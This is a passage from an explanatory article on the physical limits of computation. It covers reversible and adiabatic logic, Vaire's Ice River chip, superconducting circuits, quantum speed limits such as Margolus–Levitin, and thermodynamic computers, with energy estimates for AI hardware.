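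½ kT ln(1/ε) per bit sent.

At one error in 10¹⁵ bits, this is 17 kT, or 7 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. Such a channel releases heat only when the input changes from one bit to the next, so the most energy-efficient signal changes rarely, even though it carries less information per use of the channel.

Long-distance links also lose their signal energy, because the receiver absorbs it. Shannon's kT ln 2 per bit is therefore a practical minimum for these links, and the minimum is higher for light. A photon at the usual telecommunications wavelength carries about 31 kT at room temperature. A simple receiver that detects pulses of light needs an average of about 10 photons per bit, or roughly 300 kT, to keep errors below one in a billion.

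Landauer's argument rules out a universal minimum energy for moving a bit, but the links that engineers build do have minimums, about 17 to 300 kT per bit in these examples. Present electrical links and memory use 0.25 to 10 pJ per bit, which is 6.5 to 8 orders of magnitude above the 17 kT minimum. Optical links are about 7 orders of magnitude above their own minimum.

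## Computing without erasing information

Landauer's bound applies only to operations that lose information. A machine that could undo every step would lose none, so the bound would set no minimum for its operations, although quantum limits on speed would still apply. Such a machine needs logic gates that keep enough information to run backwards. To save much energy, it must also recover the electrical energy that represents each bit, which in present chips is more than ten thousand times the Landauer bound.

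### Gates that run backwards

A gate is reversible if each output can come from only one input, which rules out AND and OR, as IEEE's *Reversible Computing* explains. The Toffoli gate, named after the computer scientist Tommaso Toffoli, can compute AND reversibly because it keeps its inputs. It takes three bits, a, b and c, and flips c only if a and b are both 1:

(a, b, c) → (a, b, c XOR (a AND b)).

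If c starts at 0, it ends up as a AND b.

| Input a, b, c | Output a, b, c |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |

The Toffoli gate flips a bit c only when two other bits, a and b, are both 1. If c starts at 0, it ends as a AND b. The gate also keeps a and b, so the four possible inputs give four different outputs and no information is lost. An ordinary AND gate loses 1.19 bits on average when its inputs are equally likely. Applying the Toffoli gate again restores the original bits. Starting with c at 1 gives NAND, from which designers can build any logic circuit. Fixing b at 1 gives the controlled NOT gate, which copies a into c if c starts at 0.

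Each AND computed this way needs a fresh bit set to 0. A long calculation fills the memory with intermediate results, and erasing them would release the heat the gates avoided. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?*, Landauer gave up on reversible machines for this reason.

### Clearing the workspace

In 1973 Charles Bennett found a way to clear the intermediate results without erasing them:

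1. Run the computation forwards, keeping every intermediate result.
2. Copy the answer into blank memory.
3. Run the computation backwards, which returns the workspace to zeros.

For example, a machine can compute a AND b AND c by using one Toffoli gate to put a AND b into a blank bit and another to combine that bit with c in a second blank bit. A controlled NOT copies the answer. Repeating the two Toffoli gates in reverse order then clears both workspace bits. This leaves only the inputs and the answer, but takes five gates instead of two. Erasing the inputs when they are no longer needed still releases heat.

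The method roughly doubles the number of steps, but the memory it needs grows with the length of the computation. Bennett's 1989 method uses much less memory but takes more time (Quanta Magazine reverses this tradeoff). It divides the computation into segments and saves a checkpoint of the machine's full state after each one. After k segments, it runs backwards to clear all the checkpoints except the last. It then treats those k segments as one longer segment and repeats the procedure at the next level. With n levels, it covers kⁿ segments in (2k − 1)ⁿ segment runs and holds at most n(k − 1) + 1 checkpoints at once.

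The table applies these formulas to a computation of 1,024 segments.

| Method | Segment runs | Time compared with an ordinary computer | Most checkpoints held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bennett 1973 | 2,047 | 2 times | 1,024 |
| Bennett 1989, k = 4, n = 5 | 16,807 | 16 times | 16 |
| Bennett 1989, k = 2, n = 10 | 59,049 | 58 times | 11 |

A computation that takes T steps and S units of memory can run reversibly in time proportional to T^(1+ε) and memory proportional to S log T. The designer can choose any ε above zero, but the memory needed rises steeply as ε shrinks. The extra steps also use energy, so a reversible machine that takes 16 times as many steps saves energy only if each step uses less than a sixteenth of the energy of an original step.

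### Charging a wire slowly

Adiabatic switching avoids most of the ½CV² of heat that ordinary CMOS releases at each switch. It uses a supply, called a power clock, whose voltage rises and falls gradually enough that the wire's voltage stays close to the supply's.

Delivering a charge of CV evenly over a time t takes a current of CV/t. A current I loses power I²R in a resistance R, so the total loss is

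E = (CV/t)² × R × t = (RC/t) CV².

When the charging time t is much longer than RC, the circuit's natural response time, the loss is 2RC/t times the usual ½CV². *RENESIS* (2026), a paper on designing adiabatic circuits, stresses that this formula sets no minimum loss, and that an energy figure for such a circuit means little unless its speed is also given.

The one-millimetre wire in the earlier example lost 49 fJ per abrupt switch. Its capacitance is 0.2 picofarads, so if the driving transistor has a resistance of 1,000 ohms, the time constant RC is 0.2 nanoseconds. Ramping the voltage over 2 nanoseconds loses 9.8 fJ, and ramping it over 20 nanoseconds loses 0.98 fJ. Each clock cycle includes a ramp up, a hold, a ramp down and a pause. If these are equally long, the clock runs at 125 megahertz with the shorter ramp and 12.5 megahertz with the longer one, while AI chips run at well over a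 gigahertz.

Halving the clock speed of a reversible chip halves the energy per operation. The chip also does half as many operations per second, so its power falls to a quarter. Two half-speed chips can then do the work of one full-speed chip with half the power. In *Vaire Computing aims to tame the AI energy crisis* (von Hippel, 2025), Hannah Earley, co-founder of the London start-up Vaire Computing, says that halving the clock speed cuts energy by a factor of four, but this is true only of energy per second. In an ordinary chip at a fixed voltage, a slower clock doesn't reduce the switching energy per operation.

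*Associative Memory For Reversible Programming and Charge Recovery* gives three rules for recovering the charge. A circuit must never turn on a transistor that has a voltage across it, turn off a transistor that is carrying current, or leave charge where the supply can't retrieve it. Because of these rules, reversible logic matters even in chips that dissipate far more energy than the Landauer bound. To empty a wire gradually, the circuit has to connect it to a supply at the same voltage, so some other part of the circuit must still record whether the wire is at 1 or 0. If that record is gone, the circuit can only discharge the wire abruptly, which on the example wire can turn 12 million kT into heat, compared with Landauer's 0.7 kT.

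### Leakage, resonators and extra transistors

Slowing the clock reduces the resistive loss but gives the transistors more time to leak. If the example wire's transistors leak one billionth of an ampere throughout the cycle, a ramp of about 120 nanoseconds uses the least total energy. Charging and discharging the wire then takes 0.66 fJ, about 1/150 of the usual 98 fJ, but the clock runs at only 2 megahertz. With ten times the leakage, the best saving falls to a factor of 47. *Quantum Foundations of Classical Reversible Computing* (Frank and Shukla, 2021) likewise places the best ramp time between the time a device takes to settle and the time over which its state leaks away.

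Many adiabatic designs also lose energy because their transistors stop conducting before the wire reaches the supply voltage. *Reversible Computing with Fast, Fully Static, Fully Adiabatic CMOS* (2020) describes a family of circuits meant to avoid this loss, which leaves leakage as the main obstacle within the logic.

A resonator, usually a circuit containing a coil, must also store the energy that comes back from the wires until the next cycle. Its quality factor, Q, is 2π times the energy it stores divided by the energy it loses per cycle, so it can reuse energy about Q/2π times. Coils built on silicon typically have a Q of 5 to 20, enough to reuse the energy one to three times. Reusing it 4,000 times would require a Q of about 25,000. A slower clock doesn't solve this problem, because a coil's Q generally falls at lower frequencies. Engineers have proposed using tiny mechanical resonators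 in adiabatic circuits. These can have a much higher Q but would be harder to combine with ordinary chips.

The circuits are also larger. Many designs represent each bit on two wires, one carrying the bit and the other its opposite, which *RENESIS* says roughly doubles the number of devices. Researchers at MIT built working reversible chips in the 1990s, but extra components and longer circuit paths used up some of the energy the chips saved, according to Kahn (2025), in *Startup working on ‘reversible computing’ chip for AI says initial tests show*.

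### The Ice River chip

Vaire's test chip, Ice River, made with a 22-nanometre CMOS process, combines reversible logic with a resonator on the same piece of silicon. Michael Frank, who worked on the MIT chips and is now at Vaire, told Science News that no earlier chip had combined the two (*This experimental computer chip reuses energy*). The power clock has a trapezoidal waveform, which holds the voltage steady at the top and bottom so that neighbouring circuits can switch during those pauses.

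The chip achieved energy-recovery factors of 1.77 for an array of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder at a data frequency of 500 megahertz, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*. Simulations had predicted a factor of 2. Vaire's *The Technology of Near-Zero Energy Computing* defines the factor as the energy used by the logic divided by the energy lost per cycle. A conventional circuit has a factor of 1, and the fraction of energy recovered is 1 minus 1/factor. The capacitors therefore recovered 44% of the energy and the adder 29%, which fits the saving of about 30% reported by Science News. A resonator with a Q of 11 could achieve a factor of about 1.77, so the coil may already be the main limit.

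Vaire took the measurements itself in August 2025. Quantum Zeitgeist dates the announcement to March, but Kahn reported in May that the chips were still on their way from the factory. The widely quoted 50% saving in that report came from a simulation of the resonator alone.

It isn't clear that Ice River beat a good conventional circuit. Science News describes the baseline as a regular chip performing the same computation, but Quantum Zeitgeist describes it as a standard square-wave driver. If that driver powered the same reversible adder, the test measured how much energy the resonator saved but not how much the adder's extra transistors used. An adder that switched twice the usual capacitance would still use 1.4 times as much energy as a conventional one, even after the resonator cut its consumption by a factor of 1.41. Some accounts attribute the 1.41 figure to the chip's shift register,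 which moves bits without computing anything.

Before the test, Neal Anderson of the University of Massachusetts Amherst told Kahn that the significant result would be to beat a conventional chip, with standard circuits and clocking, at the same computation. Earley told Clarke, in *Vaire tips ‘reversible computing’ circuit that recycles 50% of energy*, that Vaire had kept Ice River's logic simple and unoptimised and would not aim for competitive performance until its second chip. Erik DeBenedictis, who runs the computing company Zettaflops, told Science News that Vaire was nevertheless "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it.

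The news on Vaire's website up to September 2026 includes no results from a second chip. In April 2026, Peddie described the company's silicon as proof of concept in *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips*. Vaire plans a commercial chip for 2027 or 2028, according to von Hippel.

eeNews Europe's *Vaire co-founders discuss adiabatic reversible computing* reports that the company's long-term goal is an AI processor nearly 4,000 times as energy-efficient as conventional silicon. Von Hippel describes this figure as a theoretical estimate. Reaching it would require recovering 99.975% of the energy on every cycle. The adder's factor of 1.41 is only 4% of the way there on a logarithmic scale.

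Vaire's target of a 4,000-fold gain over Rubin at 8 bits would give about 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/J, roughly 30 times the estimated limit for ordinary CMOS. Each operation would still use about 6,000 kT, or 18 kT per gate in a 340-gate multiplier, so Vaire could meet the target without any gate going below the Landauer bound. Most of the gain would come from recovering signal energy.

### Superconducting circuits

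Superconductors carry steady currents without resistance, which removes the main loss in adiabatic CMOS. In adiabatic quantum-flux-parametron (AQFP) logic, the direction of a current in a small superconducting loop represents a bit. A gradually rising control current splits the loop's single energy well into two, and a weak input current tips the loop towards one of them. If the input is still present when the control current falls, the loop retraces its path and returns most of the energy.

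*Systematic method to evaluate energy dissipation in adiabatic quantum-flux-parametron logic* (Yamae, Takeuchi and Yoshikawa, 2019) reports that simulated adiabatic quantum-flux-parametron (AQFP) gates use less than kT per switch and no power when idle. Measured figures were higher, and *Ballistic reversible gates matched to bit storage* (2018) cites 180 kT at 4 K for AQFP and a few kT for a shift register based on a related device. It also describes a working reversible AQFP gate with three inputs. In simulations, the energy loss falls in proportion to clock speed, as in CMOS.

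*Beyond Moore's technologies* (2017) notes that the Landauer bound doesn't limit reversible superconducting circuits. *Demonstration of Superconductor Shift Registers with Energy Dissipation Below Landauer's Thermodynamic Limit* (2025) supports this by reporting shift registers that stayed under the bound, which is possible because shifting a bit doesn't erase it.

These figures exclude the energy used for refrigeration. The 180 kT measured at 4 K is 10⁻²⁰ joules. An ideal refrigerator would raise the total to 180 kT at room temperature. A large real one needs at least three times the ideal work, which would bring the total to about 540 kT. That is still about 22 times less than the 12,000 kT an H100 uses per switch. Small refrigerators are much less efficient and could cancel most of this advantage.

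The same correction for cooling applies to a superconducting memory bit reported in October 2026. Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, reports that it uses about five times the limit at −269 °C, with a claimed million-fold advantage over present chips before cooling. Including a large refrigerator would reduce that advantage to about 4,500-fold at best. The refrigerator's fixed losses must also be spread over a lot of computation, so this technology suits large data centres better than single chips.

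### Neural networks on reversible hardware

Most of a neural network's arithmetic is easy to reverse. It consists of multiplying a parameter w by an input x and adding the product to a running sum s:

(w, x, s) → (w, x, s + wx).

Subtracting wx from a running total undoes the step that added it, and the network keeps the weight w and input x anyway. This works exactly for whole numbers but not for ordinary floating-point numbers, because each addition may round away some digits.

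The multiplier's internal results still need clearing. In *Energy Recovery and Logical Reversibility in Adiabatic CMOS Multiplier*, Hänninen, Lu and colleagues (2013) simulated a multiplier that clears them with "Bennett clocking". The power clock switches on rows of gates in order, then switches them off in reverse order, so every gate still has its inputs when it discharges. This needs few extra gates, but the multiplier can't start its next calculation until the whole sequence has finished.

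Information is lost mainly between the large multiplications. Rounding a 32-bit sum to 8 bits discards 24 bits. ReLU, a common function, replaces every negative number with 0, so the original number can't be recovered from the output. Normalisation rescales a list of numbers and loses the original scale, and softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, gives the same output if every score rises by the same amount. Undoing these steps requires storing their inputs or the discarded information.

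But a reversible chip could erase these intermediate values. Llama 3.1 70B produces about 50 million of them per token with 8,192 tokens of context, mostly attention scores. At 32 bits each, that is 1.6 billion bits for about 160 billion operations, or 0.01 bits per operation. Even at 12,000 kT per bit, erasing them would take only 8 × 10⁻⁸ joules, about a millionth of the energy of the arithmetic in the earlier example. Bennett's method would then be needed only within each multiplication and sum, which would avoid most of the extra time and memory it requires.

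Training needs many intermediate results again when it works out how to change the parameters. In 2017 Aidan Gomez and colleagues designed a reversible network to avoid storing them. It splits each layer's input into x₁ and x₂ and calculates

y₁ = x₁ + F(x₂) and y₂ = x₂ + G(y₁).

Given the outputs, the network can recover x₂ by subtracting G(y₁) from y₂, and then x₁ by subtracting F(x₂) from y₁. F and G can be any functions, including ones that lose information. This structure was designed to save memory on ordinary chips, but it would also suit reversible hardware.

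Neural networks also tolerate slow clocks because thousands of multiplications can run in parallel. Rodolfo Rosini, Vaire's chief executive, told Kahn that earlier reversible designs tried to compete with general-purpose processors, where slowness was a serious handicap. Vaire instead uses many slow cores, as a graphics processor does. This approach works well for training and large batches of requests, but less well for a single user's reply, because each token depends on the one before it and each layer on the previous layer, so extra cores can't remove all the delay.

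Reversible arithmetic also doesn't reduce the energy used by conventional memory. In the earlier example of 56 users sharing a model, arithmetic took 0.08 of the 0.22 joules per token, so even arithmetic that used no energy would save only about a third of the total. A much larger gain would require recovering energy from the memory and the wires too.

### The cost objection

The main economic objection to reversible computing is that electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing. *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)*, a sceptical essay, puts energy at 5% to 10% of data-centre costs. Ho and colleagues give a similar figure for the H100, which uses about a tenth of its price in electricity over five years. Even if a reversible chip used no energy, it would be worth at most 10% more to a buyer than a conventional chip that did the same amount of work.

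Energy per operation falls in proportion to clock speed, so a tenfold saving from a slower clock requires ten times as many circuits for the same output. Vaire describes the trade-off as slightly more silicon at somewhat lower frequencies, which seems plausible for a modest saving but not for a factor of 4,000. TechRadar's *'More like a pendulum than a hammer'* expresses doubt that a 30% saving would persuade the largest data-centre operators to invest.

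The objection is weaker where power is scarce, because every watt saved allows more computing. Cooler chips could also sit closer together or in stacks, with less cooling equipment and shorter wires. But stacking saves space more than manufacturing cost, since manufacturers still have to make every layer. Aatmesh Shrivastava, a computer engineer at Northeastern University, made a similar point to Science News about packing more chips together to make up for their slowness.

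The sceptical essay predicts that chips will eventually stop improving, after which competition will lower their price and owners will keep them for decades. That would weaken the essay's own objection to reversible computing, because electricity would make up a larger share of the total cost. Over 20 years at the same annual rate, an H100's electricity would be 29% of the combined cost of the chip and its electricity, and more if the chip were cheaper. The essay also accepts that reversible computing could be attractive in space, where energy is expensive and heat is hard to remove.

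Its other objections are that reversible designs are complicated, never perfectly reversible, and harder to protect from errors. Ordinary logic gates restore a weakened signal to full voltage at every stage, but *RENESIS* notes that the transistor networks in its adiabatic circuits don't. An error can also leave wrong bits in the workspace after the backward run that should clear it. The unavoidable heat from correcting errors is tiny if errors are rare, averaging about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ kT per operation at one error in 10¹⁵ operations. The circuits that detect and correct the errors would use far more energy than that and would take up chip area.

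## Quantum limits on speed for a given energy

A perfectly reversible machine would have no minimum heat per operation, but it would still need energy to run fast, because quantum mechanics limits how quickly a system with a given energy can change. The machine only has to contain this energy, not use it up, so this is a different kind of limit from the Landauer bound.

### The Margolus–Levitin theorem

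A digital computer works by moving between states that a measurement can tell apart with certainty. Physicists call such states orthogonal. In 1998 two researchers at Boston University, Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that a system with average energy E above its lowest possible energy needs at least

t = h/(4E)

to get from any state to an orthogonal one. Here h is Planck's constant, 6.63 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. One joule therefore allows at most 6 × 10³³ such changes per second.

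The proof is short. A quantum state generally combines several energy levels. If pₙ is the probability of finding the system at energy Eₙ, the overlap between its starting state and its state at time t is

S(t) = Σ pₙ exp(−2πiEₙt/h).

The overlap starts at 1 and reaches 0 when the new state is orthogonal to the old one. Each term in the sum is like a clock hand that turns at a speed proportional to its energy, and S is zero only when the hands cancel. Low-energy hands turn slowly, so cancelling takes time. To find out how much, Margolus and Levitin used the inequality cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x), which holds for every x from zero upwards. Setting x = 2πEₙt/h and averaging over the levels gives

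Re S ≥ 1 − 4Et/h + (2/π) Im S.

When S is zero, so are its real and imaginary parts, which leaves 4Et/h ≥ 1.

A system in an equal combination of the energies 0 and 2E reaches this limit, flipping between two states 4E/h times per second. Most computations need more than two states, and Margolus and Levitin showed that over a long sequence of different states the maximum rate is half as high, 2E/h, or 3 × 10³³ changes per second for each joule.

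An older bound, published by Leonid Mandelstam and Igor Tamm in 1945, has the same form but uses the spread in energy, ΔE, instead of the average. A system can have a small average energy and a huge spread, so the older bound didn't rule out very fast changes in a low-energy system. *Observing crossover between quantum speed limits* (2021) reports an experiment with a single atom in a potential well. In one regime the Mandelstam–Tamm bound was stricter throughout, and in another the Margolus–Levitin bound became stricter at longer times. Few systems can reach the Margolus–Levitin bound exactly. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) proves that a large class of partly random states never reaches it, including any state in thermal equilibrium above absolute zero.

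### Energy held and energy used

In *Computational capacity of the universe*, the MIT physicist Seth Lloyd illustrates the theorem with an atomic nucleus whose spin stores a bit. A magnetic field flips the spin, and the interaction energy between the spin and the field determines how long the flip takes. This energy must be present during the flip, but it need not become heat.

The Landauer bound sets the minimum heat, in joules, released per erased bit at any speed. The Margolus–Levitin bound sets the maximum number of operations per second for each joule in the machine, and the same joule can be reused in the next step. Sharma describes Lloyd's limits as lying further beyond the FLOP/J figures of present chips, but the two can't be compared directly because Lloyd's limits are based on the energy a machine contains, while FLOP/J is based on the energy it uses.

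At ordinary speeds, the quantum limit requires very little energy. One operation per nanosecond needs 1.7 × 10⁻²⁵ joules, about 17,000 times less than the heat from erasing one bit at room temperature. The two energies become equal only when a single gate performs 17 trillion operations per second, or one every 58 femtoseconds (millionths of a nanosecond).

Present chips run far below the speed limit. An H100 uses about 12,000 kT per switch, or 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, enough in principle to flip a bit in 3 billionths of a nanosecond. Its clock cycle is more than 100 million times longer. In *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, Reilly and Lloyd (2025) attribute such gaps to each logic gate moving millions of electrons. That seems too many for a gate alone, since a modern transistor with the capacitance they give, 0.1 femtofarads, holds only about 440 electrons at 0.7 V, although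 a millimetre of wire holds nearly a million. Their basic explanation still holds, because a chip spreads its energy over many particles to represent one bit.

Gate speed also depends on the control system that triggers the gates. Woods (2024), in *Quantum Frequential Computing*, derived how gate speed can grow with power, defined as the machine's starting energy divided by its running time. If the control system behaves classically, the gate rate grows only with the square root of the power, so doubling the speed takes four times the power. A control system in suitable quantum states could make the rate grow almost in proportion to power, even if the data were ordinary bits. Woods proved that such machines are possible in theory, but nobody has built one.

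### A one-kilogram computer

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), Lloyd calculated how fast a one-kilogram, one-litre computer could run. The most energy it could devote to computing is the energy of its entire mass, mc², or 9.0 × 10¹⁶ joules. Multiplying by 4/h gives a limit of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Splitting the energy among more gates makes each gate slower but leaves the total rate unchanged.

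The machine's memory depends on its entropy, because a system with 2ⁿ possible states can store n bits. Lloyd estimated the largest possible entropy by treating the whole kilogram as light trapped in the litre. This gives 2.1 × 10³¹ bits at 587 million kelvin, which is nearly 40 times the temperature of the centre of the Sun and too hot for atoms to survive. Lloyd compares the memory to a thermonuclear explosion, and nobody knows how to contain or program such a system. Each bit could flip about 10¹⁹ times per second. A bit could flip 10¹⁰ times while light crossed the box, so the machine would have to work mostly in parallel.

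Compressing the computer shortens the time a signal takes to cross it but reduces its memory. At the extreme, it becomes a black hole 3 × 10⁻²⁷ metres across, which runs at the same speed and stores 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits. Lloyd estimates that it would evaporate in 10⁻¹⁹ seconds, after about 10³² operations.

Lloyd also considered a kilogram of ordinary matter that stores one bit per atom. The electrical forces between electrons and nuclei allow about 10¹⁵ operations per bit per second, or 10⁴⁰ per second in total. By the theorem, each bit needs about one electronvolt to run at that rate, a typical energy for a chemical bond. The whole kilogram would need 1.7 million joules, about 40% of what a kilogram of TNT releases.

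| One kilogram in the form of | Bits | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation in one litre | 2 × 10³¹ | 5 × 10⁵⁰ |
| A black hole | 4 × 10¹⁶ | 5 × 10⁵⁰ |
| Ordinary matter, one bit per atom | 10²⁵ | 10⁴⁰ |

### Bremermann's limit

Lloyd's maximum speed is close to an older figure. In *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination*, the mathematician Hans Bremermann (1962) conjectured that no computer or living thing can process more than 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second per gram, or 2 × 10⁵⁰ per kilogram. He considered information stored in energy levels and took Heisenberg's uncertainty principle to limit how precisely those levels can be measured. On this reading, levels less than h/Δt apart cannot be distinguished in a time Δt, so a mass m can process at most mc²Δt/h bits in that time. Bremermann rounded the resulting rate up generously, and the unrounded value, mc²/h bits per second,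 is exactly a quarter of Lloyd's figure.

The reasoning was weaker than the result because, as Lloyd points out, physicists have since shown that measuring an energy precisely doesn't have to take that long. The Margolus–Levitin theorem avoids this problem because it limits how fast a state can change, not how fast anyone can measure its energy.

Bremermann wanted to show that faster computers would never solve some problems by trying every possibility. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running for as long as the Earth has existed, could process at most about 10⁹³ bits, while chess has about 10¹²⁰ possible sequences of moves. Lloyd later calculated that all the matter in the observable universe could have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ operations since the Big Bang.

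### Errors and heat

Lloyd's maximum speed assumes that the machine makes no mistakes. Correcting errors leaves behind unwanted information that a machine with limited memory must eventually erase, so the Landauer bound applies again. At 587 million kelvin, the bound is 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules per bit.

Errors arise throughout the computer's volume, but the heat can leave only through its surface. Thermal radiation from a ten-centimetre cube at that temperature could carry away about 7 × 10⁴⁰ bits per second. At 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, the machine can therefore tolerate only about one error in 10¹⁰ operations. Even at that error rate, 4 × 10²⁶ watts would have to flow in and out, slightly more than the Sun's output. The machine would replace all its mc² of energy several times per nanosecond. Lloyd concludes that it would have to run more slowly than quantum mechanics allows.

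The black hole needs a lower error rate because it performs far more operations over its lifetime than it has bits in which to store the errors. By Reilly and Lloyd's formula, a one-kilogram black hole could tolerate only about one error in 2 × 10¹⁵ operations. Reilly and Lloyd doubt that anyone could program a black hole, even in principle.

### Jordan's objection

Everything so far assumes that each operation takes the computer to an orthogonal state. Jordan (2017) showed in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* that a quantum computer's operations don't have to do this.

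Jordan's design uses a quantum register as a clock that records how many gates the machine has applied. Each time the clock advances one step, the corresponding gate acts on the data. The clock moves like a particle along a line, and Jordan starts it spread over about as many steps as the program has gates. He pads both ends of the program with steps that do nothing, so that no gate has acted at the start and the clock is almost certain to be found past the last gate at the end.

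A widely spread particle can move with very little energy. Its position after one step overlaps almost completely with its position before, so the machine passes through only about three orthogonal states, however long the program is. When each gate acts is very uncertain, but the gates still act in the right order because their times shift together. In Jordan's worked example, which succeeds at least 88% of the time, the program could have a million gates, even though the energy and running time would permit at most 46 moves between orthogonal states.

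In *Computing with a single qubit faster than the computation quantum speed limit*, Sinitsyn (2017) made a related argument using non-orthogonal states of a single quantum bit. The review *Quantum speed limits* (2017) accepts Jordan's conclusion that energy alone doesn't determine computing speed.

Jordan's machine obeys the theorem, so the objection refutes only the claim that the theorem limits every possible kind of computation. The bound still applies to ordinary digital computers because each of their bits must be readable after every step. In Jordan's machine, checking the clock halfway through would fix it at one position and destroy the low-energy state.

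With interactions of fixed strength, the simplest version of the design takes time proportional to the square of the number of gates, so it saves energy but is not fast. Jordan's second version keeps a steady speed while its energy spread shrinks, but its average energy is well above the minimum. Making either version arbitrarily fast at a fixed energy would require ever stronger interactions, and Jordan left open whether some other design could avoid that. It is also unknown whether such a machine could withstand noise.

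Jordan suggests that a general speed limit could come from how densely a machine can pack its bits and how fast signals travel between them. Light takes 10⁻¹⁸ seconds to travel between bits 0.3 nanometres apart, which is about the spacing of atoms in a solid.

Borsten and Kim (2026), in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, argue that energy also limits the use of relativity to speed up computation. A computer placed where time passes faster would finish sooner by its user's clock. This speed-up can grow exponentially with time, but only at a rate proportional to the highest energy that the computer and its user can withstand.

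### Learning machines made of ordinary matter

These limits will not constrain any learning machine built from ordinary matter, because materials and heat impose much stricter ones. Reilly and Lloyd argue instead that the theorem forces AI systems to trade speed against energy efficiency. But a chip's clock would have to run thousands of times faster before the energy the theorem requires matched the heat from erasing one bit. A bit with the 63 kT barrier needed for reliable storage already involves enough energy to flip 1.6 × 10¹⁵ times per second.

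Solids seem to stop working as switches at about the same speed. *The speed limit of optoelectronics* finds that light can control currents in solids at a maximum of about 10¹⁵ cycles per second. Above that rate, electrons jump into neighbouring energy bands and start moving the wrong way. Sennary, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Light-induced quantum tunnelling current in graphene*, switched a current in 630 billionths of a nanosecond, equivalent to 1.6 × 10¹⁵ times per second, although they needed ultrafast laser pulses.

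Today's processors are far below even Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter. *Probing the Planck scale with quantum computation* (2026) cites a graphics chip of 744 cubic millimetres that performs 3.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. That much silicon weighs about 1.7 grams, so a kilogram of such chips would perform 2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. Even if each operation is counted as a few hundred gate operations, the gap is about 19 orders of magnitude.

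Heat would stop engineers long before they closed that gap. At 10⁴⁰ operations per second and room temperature, correcting one error per 10¹⁵ operations would release at least 1.5 megawatts of heat from one kilogram of matter. If every operation erased a bit, the heat would be 3 × 10¹⁹ watts, more than 100 times the power of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

Training Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, or about 10²⁸ gate operations at 340 gates per operation. Under the quantum limit, a machine would need to contain only 2 millionths of a joule to perform them all in one second. If each gate erased one bit, the Landauer bound would require at least 37 million joules of heat, however long the training took.

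## Computing with thermal noise and continuous signals

Digital machines use energy to stop thermal noise from changing their bits. Storing a bit reliably takes a barrier of about 63 kT, and an H100 uses about 12,000 kT each time it switches one. But much of machine learning needs randomness. Image generators start from random noise, and language models usually draw each token at random according to its probability. A digital chip must produce its random numbers by arithmetic. *From Independent to Correlated Diffusion* (2026) reports a test in which a graphics processor (GPU) generated 3.56 billion 32-bit random numbers per joule, or 280 pJ each.

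Thermal noise randomly changes the state of a device whose parts hold only a few kT of energy, so the device needs no arithmetic to generate randomness. Designers of thermodynamic computers choose how the device's energy depends on its state so that useful states occur more often, then read the answer from the final state or from an average over time.

### A computation step by step

Whitelam (2025), in *Training thermodynamic computers by gradient descent*, simulated a thermodynamic computer that recognises handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of 784-pixel images. It has 74 units. Each is a quantity x that can vary continuously, such as a voltage, and together they have the energy

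V = Σ (J₂xᵢ² + J₄xᵢ⁴) + Σ bᵢxᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ.

The first sum gives every unit its own energy well. The numbers bᵢ push single units to one side, and the couplings Jᵢⱼ make units push on each other. The pixels act as extra units with fixed values. Each unit then moves according to

dxᵢ/dt = −μ ∂V/∂xᵢ + √(2μkT) ηᵢ(t),

where μ sets the speed and η is random thermal noise. The first term pulls the unit downhill in energy and the second jostles it. One classification takes four steps:

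1. Start the units at rest, with the couplings off.
2. Switch on the trained couplings and apply the image.
3. Let the units move for a fixed time, about 0.2 microseconds in a typical electrical circuit.
4. Read the ten output units, one per digit, and choose the largest.

Whitelam trained the simulated device's 63,143 adjustable numbers on a digital computer to imitate an ordinary neural network. The device classified 92.0% of test images correctly when its outputs were averaged over ten runs, compared with 97.3% for the network. Whitelam estimated that a physical version would use about 10⁵ kT per image. The network needs 26,432 multiplications, each followed by an addition, which take about 5 × 10¹² kT at 1 pJ per pair. By these estimates, the thermodynamic computer would use about 50 million times less energy per image.

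An improved simulation closed the accuracy gap. Whitelam (2026), in *The thermodynamic freedom of a thermodynamic computer*, reports 97.25% accuracy from a single noisy run per image, with the same number of units. Without the x⁴ term, the forces are linear and accuracy falls to 90.5%. Noise causes 13% of the images to be classified correctly on some runs and incorrectly on others, but overall accuracy hardly varies.

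Whitelam also compared the simulated computer with the optimal-transport bound, the minimum energy that must be dissipated to move its probability distribution in the same time. Switching the couplings on gradually brought the computer within 40% of this bound. Most of the energy then flowed back into the source of the couplings, so a real device would need a source that could store and reuse it, as adiabatic circuits do. The bound applies to this computer's particular change in distribution, and a different design might classify the same images with a smaller change.

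Running the computer faster takes more energy. Scaling up every coupling eightfold and adding noise to match gives the same answers in an eighth of the time, but releases eight times the heat.

### Solving equations with eight circuits

If the energy has no x⁴ term, the device can do linear algebra. For the energy V = ½xᵀMx − bᵀx, the average of x in thermal equilibrium is the solution of Mx = b, as *Scalable Thermodynamic Second-order Optimization* (2025) explains. The covariance of x, which measures how its components vary together, is kT times the inverse of M.

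*Thermodynamic Computing System for AI Applications* (Melanson, Abu Khater and colleagues, 2023) describes such a device, built by the start-up Normal Computing. Eight resonant circuits on a circuit board represent eight numbers, and a switchable capacitor couples each of the 28 pairs. The team inverted an 8-by-8 matrix by setting the capacitances to match it, reading the voltages 12,000 times and calculating their covariance. Three copies of the board gave similar results. The error shrank with more readings but never reached zero.

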